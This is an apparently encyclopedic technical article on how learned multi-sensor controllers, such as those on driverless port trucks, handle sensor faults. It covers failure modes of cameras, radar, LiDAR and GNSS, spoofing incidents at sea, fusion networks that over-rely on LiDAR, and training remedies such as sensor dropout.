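# Graceful degradation of learned multi-sensor controllers in critical infrastructure

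## Controllers, sensors and graceful degradation

A learned multi-sensor controller is software that controls a machine using data from several kinds of sensor. It learned all or much of its mapping from sensor data to actions through training, rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand. Driverless trucks in ports and on public roads use such software, at least to recognise what is around them. Sensors break, overheat and get dirty, often one at a time, so the controller will eventually have a partial sensor failure, in which some of its data is missing or wrong while the rest is still good. Graceful degradation is a planned loss of performance after such a fault, in which the machine loses its most safety-critical functions last.

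### A port truck with a failing LiDAR

In *CTE-MLO*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) report driving a full-size automated truck 12.1 kilometres through a large seaport in just under 35 minutes. The truck carried seven LiDARs, which are laser scanners that measure distance. One did not work at any point in the run. Another overheated and stopped sending data four times, for more than a quarter of the run in total. The longest gap lasted 328 seconds, or nearly two kilometres of driving at the truck's average speed of about 21 km/h.

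The truck's positioning software kept working because it merges points from whichever LiDARs are still delivering data. Several older methods synchronise everything to one primary LiDAR, and their estimates become unstable if it fails. On a separate run, with two of the seven LiDARs dead, the researchers tried using different numbers of the remaining ones. Every method they compared failed with a single LiDAR but worked with two or more.

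This software is a hand-written estimator, not a trained network, but it still matters to control. *UniLGL* (2025) describes a port truck with the same seven LiDARs, where the software sends real-time estimates of the truck's motion to the control level. The rest of this section uses the truck as its example and assumes that a trained network does part of the work.

### The control loop

An automated vehicle repeats four steps many times a second. It reads its sensors, combines the readings into one estimate of its own position and the objects around it (sensor fusion), plans a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The resulting movement changes what the sensors pick up next. Because the commands depend on the estimate, an error in the estimate leads to an error in the vehicle's actual position. If the estimate places the vehicle half a metre too far to the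 left, the controller steers it to the right, towards any obstacle on that side.

The sensors run at different rates. On the port vehicles in *Semantic-LiDAR-Inertial-Wheel Odometry Fusion for Robust Localization in Large-Scale Dynamic Environments* (2025), each LiDAR delivers ten scans a second, the inertial unit twenty readings, and the wheel and steering sensors fifty. For the first tenth of a second after a LiDAR fails, it looks the same as one that is between scans. A truck at 21 km/h travels about 60 centimetres in that time.

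In a modular system, separate programs carry out the steps and pass defined results to each other. *Parking Assistance for Trailer-Truck Transport Vehicles Using Sensor Fusion and Motion Planning* (2026) describes a modular design for parking articulated trucks. A transformer, a type of neural network that can weigh every part of its input against every other part, fuses the sensor data into a view from above. A planner uses a database of parking sites to generate a path, and a control program follows the path while keeping the angle between tractor and trailer within a safe limit. The fusion network needs training, but engineers can write the planner and the control program as ordinary code, as they often do in modular systems.

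In an end-to-end system, one network takes in the sensor data, outputs either a path or steering and braking commands, and learns all the processing in between in training.

Modular and end-to-end systems differ in how they handle a LiDAR that stops sending data. In a modular system, a simple program at the interface between fusion and planning can check that the list of obstacles arrived on time and contains plausible values. Frtunikj, Rupanov and colleagues, in *Adaptive Error and Sensor Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, base their fault handling on such interfaces, with precise specifications of both timing and values. An end-to-end network has no such list unless its designers add one. It turns whatever numbers it receives, including a block of zeros where the LiDAR data should be, into a path that may look normal.

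### What each sensor measures

A camera records the light that arrives from each direction. It picks up lane markings, signs and people, but a single camera cannot measure distance reliably. A stereo pair recovers some distance information by comparing two views.

LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to produce a point cloud, which is a set of 3D coordinates. The point cloud records the shape of the surroundings precisely, but not what the objects are.

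Radar does something similar with radio waves, and can also measure how fast an object is approaching. According to *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), radar works well in any light and weather, and its main weakness is that its picture is coarser than a camera's or a LiDAR's.

A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, computes its position from the timing of satellite signals. Corrections from a ground station can reduce the error to centimetres, and two antennas on one vehicle also give its heading. The receiver does not detect obstacles.

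An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation. It needs no outside signal, so it keeps working in a tunnel or under a crane. However, software has to add up its readings to get a position, so small errors accumulate.

Each kind of data is a modality, and designers fuse modalities because they overlap only in part. Frtunikj and colleagues argue that different sensors are a better and cheaper safeguard than several copies of one, because they react differently to the same conditions. Heat that stops one LiDAR, for example, may well stop an identical one. *Radar-based Automotive Localization using Landmarks in a Multimodal Sensor Graph-based Approach* (2021) reports experiments in a Hamburg container terminal that located a vehicle with radar and camera alone, on a map built from LiDAR data. Other sensors can therefore take over from LiDAR in finding the vehicle's position,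 but the test does not show whether they could also take over detecting a person standing between two containers.

### Names for what happens after a fault

Engineers have used the main terms loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the automotive literature and found that "fail-operational" could mean full function, reduced function, or just enough function to reach a stop. Their own definitions use operability and performance. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a combination of faults f, the operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The available performance p(f) is what the system can still deliver, and the nominal performance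 p_nom is what designers expect of it without faults.

| Term | Condition | The port truck after a LiDAR fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p_nom | The other LiDARs cover the gap, and the truck does its normal work |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p_nom | The truck carries on, but more slowly |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | The truck stops in a defined way and stays there |
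| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The truck drives on without a usable position |

A degraded mode is a defined way of working with reduced capability, such as a lower speed limit for the truck while a LiDAR is out. Graceful degradation is the plan that links the outcomes of successive failures: the truck keeps full service after losing one LiDAR, drives slowly after losing several, and stops before the last one fails.

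Such a plan can be mechanical. In the scheme of Frtunikj and colleagues, every sensor, actuator and program has a degradation level, from 0 for full function up to N for no data, and logical rules combine the levels. The rules for automatic braking for pedestrians use the levels of the camera, the radar, the brake and the detection software. The developer of each function has to write its rules in advance, since only the developer knows which parts the function needs. This requirement is hard to meet for a learned fusion network, because nobody decided which sensor each output should depend on.

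The minimal risk condition is the stable state that an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot continue, normally a stop in a suitable place. The term comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels. At levels 4 and 5, the system has to reach this condition without relying on a human driver, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains in a commentary on the term's ambiguity.

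Definitions differ on whether the condition is also safe. Stolte and colleagues found that one draft standard, ISO/DIS 21448, equates it with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two. In the port, for example, a truck that halts in a traffic lane under a working crane may still be a hazard. The terminology is also still changing. A 2026 amendment to the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

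A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, that it is designed for. The domain describes normal operation, but a fault can shrink it. A truck that is allowed to operate day and night with all its LiDARs working might be fit only for daylight once a LiDAR fails and it has to rely more on its cameras.

### Three demands, and a way to measure one of them

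A controller that degrades gracefully has to detect the fault, keep its remaining behaviour safe, and give up no more function than the fault requires.

A LiDAR that keeps sending wrong distances is much harder to detect than one that stops sending data, because missing scans show up quickly. The other two demands conflict with each other. A truck that stops at every irregular reading keeps its speed at zero but blocks the terminal. For cars, *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) argues that fail-safe designs are no longer sufficient when there is no driver to fall back on, and proposes restarting critical programs on computing resources that less critical ones give up.

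Stolte and colleagues attach labels such as "fail-operational" to a particular combination of faults, and one combination that designers overlooked is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. Seven LiDARs that either work or do not can fail in 127 different combinations, not counting cameras or sensors that only partly work. Automotive engineers regularly assume a single fault at a time. The seaport run, an ordinary working drive, broke that assumption four times because the overheated LiDAR dropped out when another had already failed. Stolte and colleagues themselves question whether engineers can divide the faults of a real, complex system into such neat combinations.

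Retention measures how much function survives. It is performance under a fault divided by performance with all sensors healthy:

R(f) = P(f) / P(no fault)

Suppose the healthy truck moves 40 containers in a shift, and the terminal's specification requires 32. With one LiDAR out, it slows at some corners and moves 34, so retention is 34/40 = 0.85. With three out, it moves 24, and retention falls to 0.60. A truck that stops for the whole shift has a retention of 0.

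By the definitions above, the truck with one LiDAR out is still fail-operational, because its performance of 34 exceeds the specified 32. Nominal performance can be lower than a healthy machine's maximum, so a system with a retention below 1 is not necessarily degraded. High retention does not prove safety either. A truck that keeps its full speed with no sensor coverage at one corner scores 1.0 until it has a collision. A retention figure therefore means little without a definition of "performance" and a separate measure of safety.

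### Where infrastructure uses these controllers

Critical infrastructure consists of the physical or virtual assets and systems that vital functions of society depend on. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union as its reference. The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers 11 sectors: transport, energy, drinking water, wastewater, health, food, space, digital infrastructure, banking, finance and public administration. Vehicles that combine data from cameras, radar, LiDAR and satellite positioning belong mostly to transport, where ports offer some of the clearest examples of regular use.

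Autonomous trucks have worked alongside hauliers and manually driven vehicles at Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, since June 2023 (Cracknell, 2026, *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity*). A third order, in July 2026, will bring the fleet to 100, according to Port Technology International's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*. The new trucks carry 128-line LiDAR and cameras, and *Port of Felixstowe expands European-first autonomous truck fleet to 68 units* also lists radar for the previous batch. Port Technology International's account gives no figures on sensor faults or detail on how much of the driving software is learned. In Hong Kong, six trucks without a driver's cab were working at one terminal in April 2026, according to Maritime Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong's First Autonomous Truck Fleet*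 (2026).

Elsewhere, people are more involved in the operation, or the work is only starting. The German company Fernride runs terminal tractors with nobody in the cab and one remote operator for every four vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe*. The port of Antwerp-Bruges planned a commercial pilot for autumn 2026, in which one autonomous truck would carry containers day and night between a depot and terminals across the river (Transport Online, *Autonome vrachtwagen gaat dag en nacht containers vervoeren in Antwerpse haven*, 2026). Musa (2026), in *DP World to trial autonomous logistics at Dubai’s Jebel Ali Port*, describes a rollout still in preparation at Jebel Ali in Dubai, where the operator DP World has more than 900 vehicles.

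A driverless vehicle does not necessarily have a learned controller, or even multiple sensors. *Automatic Guided Vehicles System and Its Coordination Control* (2021) describes automated vehicles at Rotterdam that navigate by transponders in the pavement. Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks under conventional signalling. A tram in a street lacks that protection, and the experimental vehicle in *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) carried three LiDARs, three radars, nine cameras and a satellite-aided inertial system. Three of the cameras were used only to read signals, which radar and LiDAR cannot do.

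*Solgenia* (2025) describes another research vehicle, an inland vessel meant for work on autonomous water taxis. It has one LiDAR, one radar, a stereo camera, a satellite receiver and inertial units. If the LiDAR fails, a different type of sensor has to fill in, whereas the port truck can fall back on six other LiDARs.

Driverless trucking has advanced further on public roads. The American company Aurora began a commercial driverless truck service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, after years of supervised testing, according to S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025). Much of the research on sensor loss also comes from road driving. It applies best to port trucks, which have similar sensors and can usually stop within a short distance, and less well to trains with long braking distances or vessels that drift after their motors stop.

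Power and water systems mostly use different sensors from the vehicles above. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones that inspect transmission towers and crawling robots that check water systems, and these do resemble those vehicles. But grid controllers rely on measurements of voltage, current and frequency, and waterworks controllers rely on pressure, flow, level and water chemistry. Traffic signals commonly use loops in the road surface, sometimes with cameras or radar. All these controllers can also lose a sensor, and the definitions in this section apply to them, but their operators can learn very little from a result about a camera substituting for a LiDAR.

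## How cameras, radar, LiDAR and satellite positioning fail

A fault affects the fusion software only through the data. An overheated LiDAR and one with a cut cable leave the same gap in the data, and the software must handle both the same way. It therefore helps to sort faults by the form of the bad data as well as by cause. Seven forms cover most cases. In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t and y(t) is the value the sensor reports.

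| Form | What arrives | Example on a port truck |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | An overheated LiDAR stops sending scans |
| Frozen data | y(t) = x(t₀), the same old reading again and again | A camera keeps sending one picture of an empty lane |
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | Every position lies a metre too far north |
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + n(t), with n(t) larger than usual | Distances scatter widely around the right value |
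| Delay | y(t) = x(t − d) | At 21 km/h, data that is 0.1 seconds late puts a wall about 60 centimetres from its real place |
| Loss of part of the field of view | Good data from some directions only | Mud covers the left third of a lens |
| Miscalibration | Good measurements, converted with the wrong mounting position or angle | A LiDAR knocked one degree out of line puts an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side |

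### Obvious faults and plausible ones

Faults that stop a sensor's data are the easiest to handle, because the software can then exclude that sensor. With other faults, data keeps arriving in the right format and often within the normal range, so the software keeps using it.

The position error that a faulty sensor causes depends on its weight in the fusion. A common method weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is the source's reported uncertainty. Suppose a truck gets its position from a satellite receiver with a σ of 2 centimetres and a LiDAR with a σ of 10 centimetres. The receiver then has 25 times the weight of the LiDAR. If it develops a bias of 3 metres but still reports a σ of 2 centimetres, the fused position is wrong by 3 × 25/26, or about 2.9 metres. If the receiver had stopped sending data instead, the truck would have relied on the LiDAR alone, with an error of perhaps 10 or 20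 centimetres.

To catch such a bias, software has to compare the receiver's output with other sensors' readings or with what the vehicle can physically do. Even these comparisons may miss a fault at first. For example, a frozen camera image looks much the same as a live one while a truck waits under a crane.

### Damage and bad weather

A sensor can deliver useless data even when it is working properly. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) surveys the sensors used to detect people and vehicles on the track where a road crosses a railway. Hail can break a camera's lens, and water that gets into the housing can short-circuit the electronics. Fog can hide people and vehicles from a camera that has no fault.

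A broken camera and a camera in fog need different responses. The broken camera needs repair, and a second one beside it can take over in the meantime. Fog affects both cameras, but they recover when it lifts. A self-test of the electronics finds nothing wrong with a camera in fog, although the vehicle may already be outside its operational design domain. Ice on the lens is an intermediate case because the camera still works but needs a heater or a cleaner to restore its view.

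Much of the equipment in the survey is fixed beside the track, so software can compare each new scan with a stored scan of the empty crossing. Detection is harder from a moving truck or vessel, whose view keeps changing. Rain and fog affect light and radio waves in the same way for fixed and moving sensors, but results from fixed equipment may overstate how well a vehicle's sensors would detect objects.

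### Cameras

Falling raindrops bend and scatter light, which darkens parts of the picture and blurs the edges of objects. Heavy snow and hail can hide the edges altogether. Drops on the lens put parts of the picture out of focus, and a layer of snow or ice can block the camera's view completely.

Fog lowers contrast across the whole image. At night, it also scatters lamplight back towards the lens, which covers the image in a bright haze. Glare from a low sun can turn part of the image white, so the camera cannot see anything in that area until the vehicle turns.

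Frames can keep arriving at the normal rate despite these problems, and an object detector that finds nobody in a grey picture outputs an empty list, just as it does for an empty road. Thermal cameras cope better with darkness and fog, but Yan and Bengtsson note that they are worse at telling objects apart.

### Radar

The survey rates radar's robustness as very high in its comparison table but calls it only moderately resilient elsewhere in the text. Wavelength partly explains this inconsistency. Fog droplets are so much smaller than a radar wave that they hardly disturb it. But many vehicle radars work at around 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, similar to the size of a large raindrop. Yan and Bengtsson cite measurements from 1988 in which rain affected radar more than any other weather did.

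Rain does two things to a radar. It weakens the echo from the target, and it adds echoes of its own. For the first effect, the survey gives a formula in which the received power varies as

S · e^(−2γr) / r⁴

Here S is the target's radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects), r is its distance, and γ grows with the rate of rainfall. Even in dry air, doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth, and rain adds an exponential loss on top. For the second effect, the ratio of the target's echo to the rain's echo varies as

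S / (r² · B)

where B measures how strongly the rain reflects. At twice the distance, the target stands out only a quarter as well. The transmitted power cancels out of this ratio, so a stronger transmitter does not help. Both formulas contain S, which means that a person, who reflects much less than a truck, is among the first things to disappear.

Radar also has limits in good weather, which become important when it has to replace another sensor. It can merge two neighbouring objects into one and miss small ones, which the survey says might include rocks, jerrycans and even children. A port truck that has lost its LiDARs should therefore keep away from places where people walk.

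### LiDAR

LiDAR uses light, so rain, snow and fog degrade it much as they degrade a camera. Drops and flakes reflect part of each laser pulse and create false points in empty air. They also weaken the rest of the pulse, so distant objects return fewer points or none.

A false LiDAR point may make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, but a missing point can hide an obstacle. LiDAR records "no return" both when a pulse fades out in fog and when it travels into open space. Software that treats "no return" as free space will therefore classify a fog bank as open road.

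Many LiDARs scan with rotating parts that wear over time. In extreme cold, lubricants work less well and materials can turn brittle. Solid-state LiDARs have no moving parts, but Yan and Bengtsson found little data on how well they last in harsh weather.

### Satellite positioning near bridges and buildings

If a building or crane blocks the direct path from a satellite and the GNSS receiver picks up a reflection instead, the signal takes longer to arrive and the receiver overestimates its distance to the satellite. These errors do not average out. *Robust Statistics vs. Machine Learning vs. Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, 2025) describes GNSS errors in difficult surroundings such as city streets as often skewed and heavy-tailed, meaning they lean to one side and very large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. Software that assumes a bell curve can therefore make serious errors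 even without an attack.

Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) achieves centimetre accuracy by using ground-station corrections and tracking the phase of the satellite's radio wave. The receiver has to calculate how many whole wavelengths lie between it and the satellite. If an interruption makes this count wrong, the measured distance jumps by one or more wavelengths (a "cycle slip").

The corrections usually come over a mobile-phone network, so a weak or lost connection can also reduce accuracy. *Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy* (Zhang, Billet and colleagues, 2026) cites an inland survey in which a receiver spent 30–40% of the time in a less accurate mode because of poor coverage.

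They also tested their own receiver on land, leaving it for about 200 seconds at a time at each of three points. With RTK corrections, its positions scattered by two or three millimetres. With satellite signals alone, the northward error averaged 1.2 metres. The researchers treated the average of the RTK readings as the true position, so the test could not detect a constant error in RTK.

With inertial data but no corrections, the northward error stayed below half a metre in 95% of readings, partly because the filter apparently still held information from earlier, more accurate positions. The receiver's reported uncertainty was much less steady, averaging 38 centimetres but exceeding a metre in about one reading in twenty. Software that weights sources by their reported uncertainty would have kept changing the receiver's weight for no good reason.

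### Drift after the signal is lost

An inertial unit can bridge a gap in satellite reception, but only for a short time. Suppose its accelerometer has a constant error b. The software adds up acceleration to get speed, so after t seconds the speed is wrong by bt. It then adds up speed to get position, and the position is wrong by

½bt²

An accelerometer error of b = 0.01 m/s², only about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after 60. Misjudging the vehicle's tilt by 0.06 degrees has the same effect.

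Wheel sensors help because they measure speed directly, but errors in heading still build up. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, recorded data from a car in a long spiral tunnel in northern China. With only inertial and wheel data, the estimated position strayed up to 386 metres from the route in the worst of three test sections, and 143 metres on average. In the other two sections, the maximum deviations were 33 and 23 metres.

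The researchers matched the shape of the car's recent track to the planned route on a map, which reduced the 386 metres to 23 without adding a sensor. They measured all these distances from the mapped route because they had no independent record of the car's true position. They warn that the matching is less reliable on long straight roads and in parallel tunnels.

Vessels have no wheels to measure distance travelled, and wind and current push them sideways. Losing satellite positioning can therefore lead to a grounding, as it did for the crewed ferry Marco Polo. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), a fault in a GPS receiver cut off the ferry's position signal off southern Sweden at two in the morning on 22 October 2023. Alarms sounded repeatedly over ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them but did nothing more, although a second receiver was working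 and they could have selected it with a switch at the chart table.

The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a ship's position from its earlier position and its movement since. It showed the ferry drifting two degrees to starboard, when it was actually drifting two or three degrees to port. An error of four or five degrees puts a ship 70 to 90 metres off course for every kilometre it sails.

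Just over three hours after the first alarms, the ferry ran over a shoal at 17 knots while the chart showed it on its planned route. Eleven minutes later, it ran hard aground and spilled heavy fuel oil along the coast. The chart now showed it drifting in water 30 metres deep.

The receiver fault was obvious, but the fallback turned it into a plausible wrong position. One radar used a different colour to mark its position as dead-reckoned, and it still showed the surroundings correctly. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority attributes the accident to poor procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS and to the crew's reliance on a single method. The same error can occur in an automated system if it passes a dead-reckoned position to the controller without marking it as such.

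### When the signal returns

Recovery can be dangerous too. Zhang and colleagues tested their receiver on a research vessel in a Belgian canal. Near and under bridges, the receiver lost RTK and fell back to less accurate modes, while its inertial unit kept the track continuous. When RTK came back, the position jumped. The jump along the vessel's course was more than a metre in two of the three bridge passages they analysed, and smaller and in the opposite direction in the third.

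The receiver probably accumulated errors under the bridge and then corrected them all at once. The new position was more accurate, but no vessel could have moved there that fast. The receiver delivered 20 positions a second, so a jump of one metre between consecutive positions implies a speed of 72 km/h. A controller that responds immediately may brake or steer hard to correct a movement that never happened.

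Designers can make the return of satellite data less abrupt. Cui and colleagues reset their filter's uncertainty when satellite reception resumes, to avoid a jump. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering a Single-Frequency GNSS Receiver to Achieve High-Precision Positioning with Relative Observations*, exclude a satellite after a cycle slip and readmit it only once it has been consistent for three steps in a row. The vehicle therefore goes without good data for slightly longer than necessary.

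### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming tends to make a GNSS receiver lose its position or compute a noisy one. A spoofed receiver keeps working normally but reports a false position, with a bias that can be kilometres in size.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) looked for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Ships send these positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which gets them from the ship's satellite receiver. The study found 31 areas where many ships reported impossible movements at the same time, and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

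A crew would immediately recognise some false positions as wrong, such as those that put ships in the eastern Mediterranean at an airport in Jordan. False positions are much harder to notice when the ship seems to move smoothly along a straight line, which was the main pattern in 14 of the 31 areas. Large ships need one or two nautical miles to stop or make a major change of course, so a crew that notices the error late may not have enough room to do either.

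The method detects only gross errors: positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and deviations of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track. An error of 50 metres could put a vessel into a canal bank or a truck into a stack of containers, but it would not appear in these figures.

#### Long Beach, January 2026

Late on the evening of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported by radio that they had lost GPS. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reconstructs the event from AIS tracks, aircraft reports and ground stations. The disturbance lasted about an hour and covered an area more than 100 miles across. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS signal disappeared for nearly an hour.

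Jumps and outages occurred in the same event, so an operator cannot assume that interference will take only one form. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward agree, but add that the data is not conclusive. Visibility was good, and all the affected ships reached port safely.

#### The MSC Antonia, May 2025

The 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that two maritime data companies attributed the grounding to GPS interference. An analyst at one of them, Pole Star Global, calls it "jamming" but describes fake signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, which is spoofing. Other ships in the Red Sea had reported hours of interference the day before. The crew was unharmed, but the ship was stuck for more than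 five weeks.

Raymaker and colleagues also report that the ship's AIS track jumped onto a straight line before the grounding. Several ships had shown false tracks in the same area in January 2025, at the same latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the same source may well have been active both times.

However, AIS data records what a ship transmitted, not what its officers saw or believed. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that the data at one point placed the ship some 80 kilometres inland, a position very unlikely to have fooled anyone. The shipping company had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Spoofing is the best-supported explanation for the false track, but how it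 led to the grounding is less certain.

The ships in both incidents had crews, so neither is evidence of how a learned controller would have responded. Officers off Long Beach could look out of the window on a clear night. A vessel without a crew would have to get the same information from its cameras and radar, and its software would have to weight those sensors more heavily than the satellite receiver.

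### One cause, several sensors

Several sensors can fail together if they depend on the same thing. A blown fuse can cut power to every sensor on its line. Sensors may also share a clock, often one set by GNSS. If that clock is wrong, working sensors can deliver data with the wrong timestamps, which has the same effect as a delay.

If a camera and a LiDAR share a bracket and a knock bends it, both sensors turn by the same angle. Their measurements of an obstacle's position still match, but both are wrong, so a test that only compares the two will find no fault.

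Bridges can block satellite signals and the mobile link that carries positioning corrections at the same time. Heavy rain degrades cameras, LiDAR and millimetre-wave radar together, though not equally, which limits the protection from mixing sensor types. Because these failures are not independent, designers cannot multiply the sensors' individual failure probabilities to get the probability that they fail together.

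GNSS interference affects every receiver in an area, so a port whose trucks all depend on satellite positioning could lose it across the whole fleet within the same minute. Stopping in place may be reasonable for one truck, but if all of them stop at once, they can block the terminal and the routes that emergency vehicles need.

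## How learned fusion copes with a missing sensor

A biased satellite receiver, as in the earlier example, can distort a truck's position more than a silent one. A simpler case shows when a faulty sensor is worse than none. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same obstacle. The first has an error variance of 1 m² and the second 4 m², so their typical errors (standard deviations) are 1 and 2 metres. The usual inverse-variance weights are

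w₁ = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

w₂ = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

While both sensors work properly, the fused distance has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, slightly lower than that of the first sensor alone. If the first sensor develops an error of 10 metres and the weights stay the same, the fused distance shifts by 0.8 × 10 = 8 metres. Using only the second sensor would have given a standard deviation of 2 metres.

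A sensor with a small fault can still be worth keeping. If the first sensor is off by b metres, the mean squared error of the fused distance is 0.64b² + 0.8, compared with 4 for the second sensor alone. Fusing both sensors therefore gives a lower error when b is below about 2.2 metres.

A sensor that stops reporting can do the same damage if software substitutes a number for the missing reading. Suppose the obstacle is 50 metres away and the second sensor reads that correctly, but the software enters zero for the first. The fused distance is then 0.2 × 50 = 10 metres, because the second sensor's weight stayed at 0.2 when it should have risen to 1. Fusion networks need a similar adjustment when a sensor drops out, and they make it only if their designers have provided for it.

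### Why fusion networks depend on one sensor

A fusion network has no single weight that an engineer could change to make it rely less on one sensor. BEVFusion, a well-known network for detecting objects around a car, uses separate encoders to turn camera images and LiDAR points into features, which are arrays of numbers describing each cell of a grid seen from above. The network joins the two arrays, and further layers turn the result into boxes around objects. During training, those layers learn how much to rely on each array. If every training example contains accurate LiDAR data, training does little to teach them to find objects from camera features alone.

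Researchers usually evaluate such networks by mean average precision (mAP). For each class of object, the detector outputs boxes with confidence scores. Precision is the share of boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises a class's precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean over all classes, with 100% for a perfect detector.

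The detection results below come from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured BEVFusion's mean average precision (mAP) at 66.9% with cameras and LiDAR, 56.4% with LiDAR alone and 1.1% with cameras alone. A comparison in *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) puts PETR, a camera-only detector, at 37.0% on the same validation scenes. The images therefore contain enough information to find many objects, but BEVFusion has not learned to use it without LiDAR.

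Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, found an even more lopsided network. CMT, which uses a transformer to combine the sensors, scored 70.1% with everything working, 60.0% without cameras and 0.3% without LiDAR. They say CMT's developers masked camera images at random during training. This may explain the imbalance, because the network was trained with missing camera images but not with missing LiDAR data.

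Zeros substituted for a missing sensor's data are still an input to the network, and if it was not trained on such input, their effect on the later layers is unknown. Li and colleagues tested four detectors while each sensor's data disappeared at random half the time. Three received zeros in place of the missing data and scored between 27% and 28%. The fourth, UniBEV, is designed to handle missing inputs and scored 35.5%, although it scored lowest of the four when all sensors were working. The detectors also differ in other ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of the zeros.

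Some designs cannot run without a particular sensor. TransFusion first finds candidate objects in the LiDAR data and then refines them with image features. *CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that TransFusion keeps 65.0 of its 67.5 points without cameras but fails without LiDAR. SparseFusion finds candidates with both sensors through separate detection stages and cannot run if either sensor is completely missing.

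The order of the stages also matters when only part of the LiDAR data is missing. With half of the LiDAR's field of view gone, TransFusion scored 31.1%, less than half its score with full LiDAR data, although the cameras still covered the whole scene. SparseFusion, which can also find candidate objects in the images, scored 54.3%.

Unlike these two, BEVFusion keeps running without LiDAR. Its output looks plausible because it still lists objects in the usual format, but it misses or misplaces almost every object.

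### Removing sensors during training

The most direct remedy is to train the network with sensors missing. Modality dropout removes whole sensor inputs at random during training, so the network also has to do its task with the remaining inputs. Ordinary dropout, an older technique, removes individual units inside a network and rarely removes everything that comes from one sensor.

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to control in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* and called it Sensor Dropout. Their network learned by trial and error to drive a car in a racing simulator. It received ten numbers about the car's motion and its position on the track, a laser scan of 19 distances, and a small colour image. The software chose with equal probability among the 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations that left at least one of these three inputs working.

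The method also makes up for the missing numbers. If sensor i supplies Kᵢ features, and cᵢ is 1 when the sensor is present and 0 when it is not, the software multiplies the remaining features by

α = ΣKᵢ / ΣcᵢKᵢ

The image supplied 87.9% of the features, so when it was missing, the formula multiplied the others by about 8. This resembles raising the second sensor's weight from 0.2 to 1 in the example above, except that the factor depends on how many features each sensor supplies, not how accurate it is.

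A network trained in this way in effect contains seven driving policies. When the camera fails, control passes from one to another within a single time step, and the car jerks if the two would steer differently. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective:

L = λ Σ (a_c(s) − a*(s))²

Here a_c(s) is the action the network outputs in situation s with sensor combination c, a*(s) is the action from the combination the network currently rates best, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Training thus pulls all the policies towards the same action in each situation.

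The researchers tried this with two learning algorithms. With one, Sensor Dropout reduced the variance in steering between sensor combinations from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the extra term reduced it to 0.014. With the other, dropout alone reduced it from 0.333 to 0.030, and the extra term made almost no further difference to steering, though it reduced the variance in acceleration. These figures measure how much the policies' actions differ in the same situations. The reductions suggest a smoother switch between sensors, but the figures don't measure how the car moved during one.

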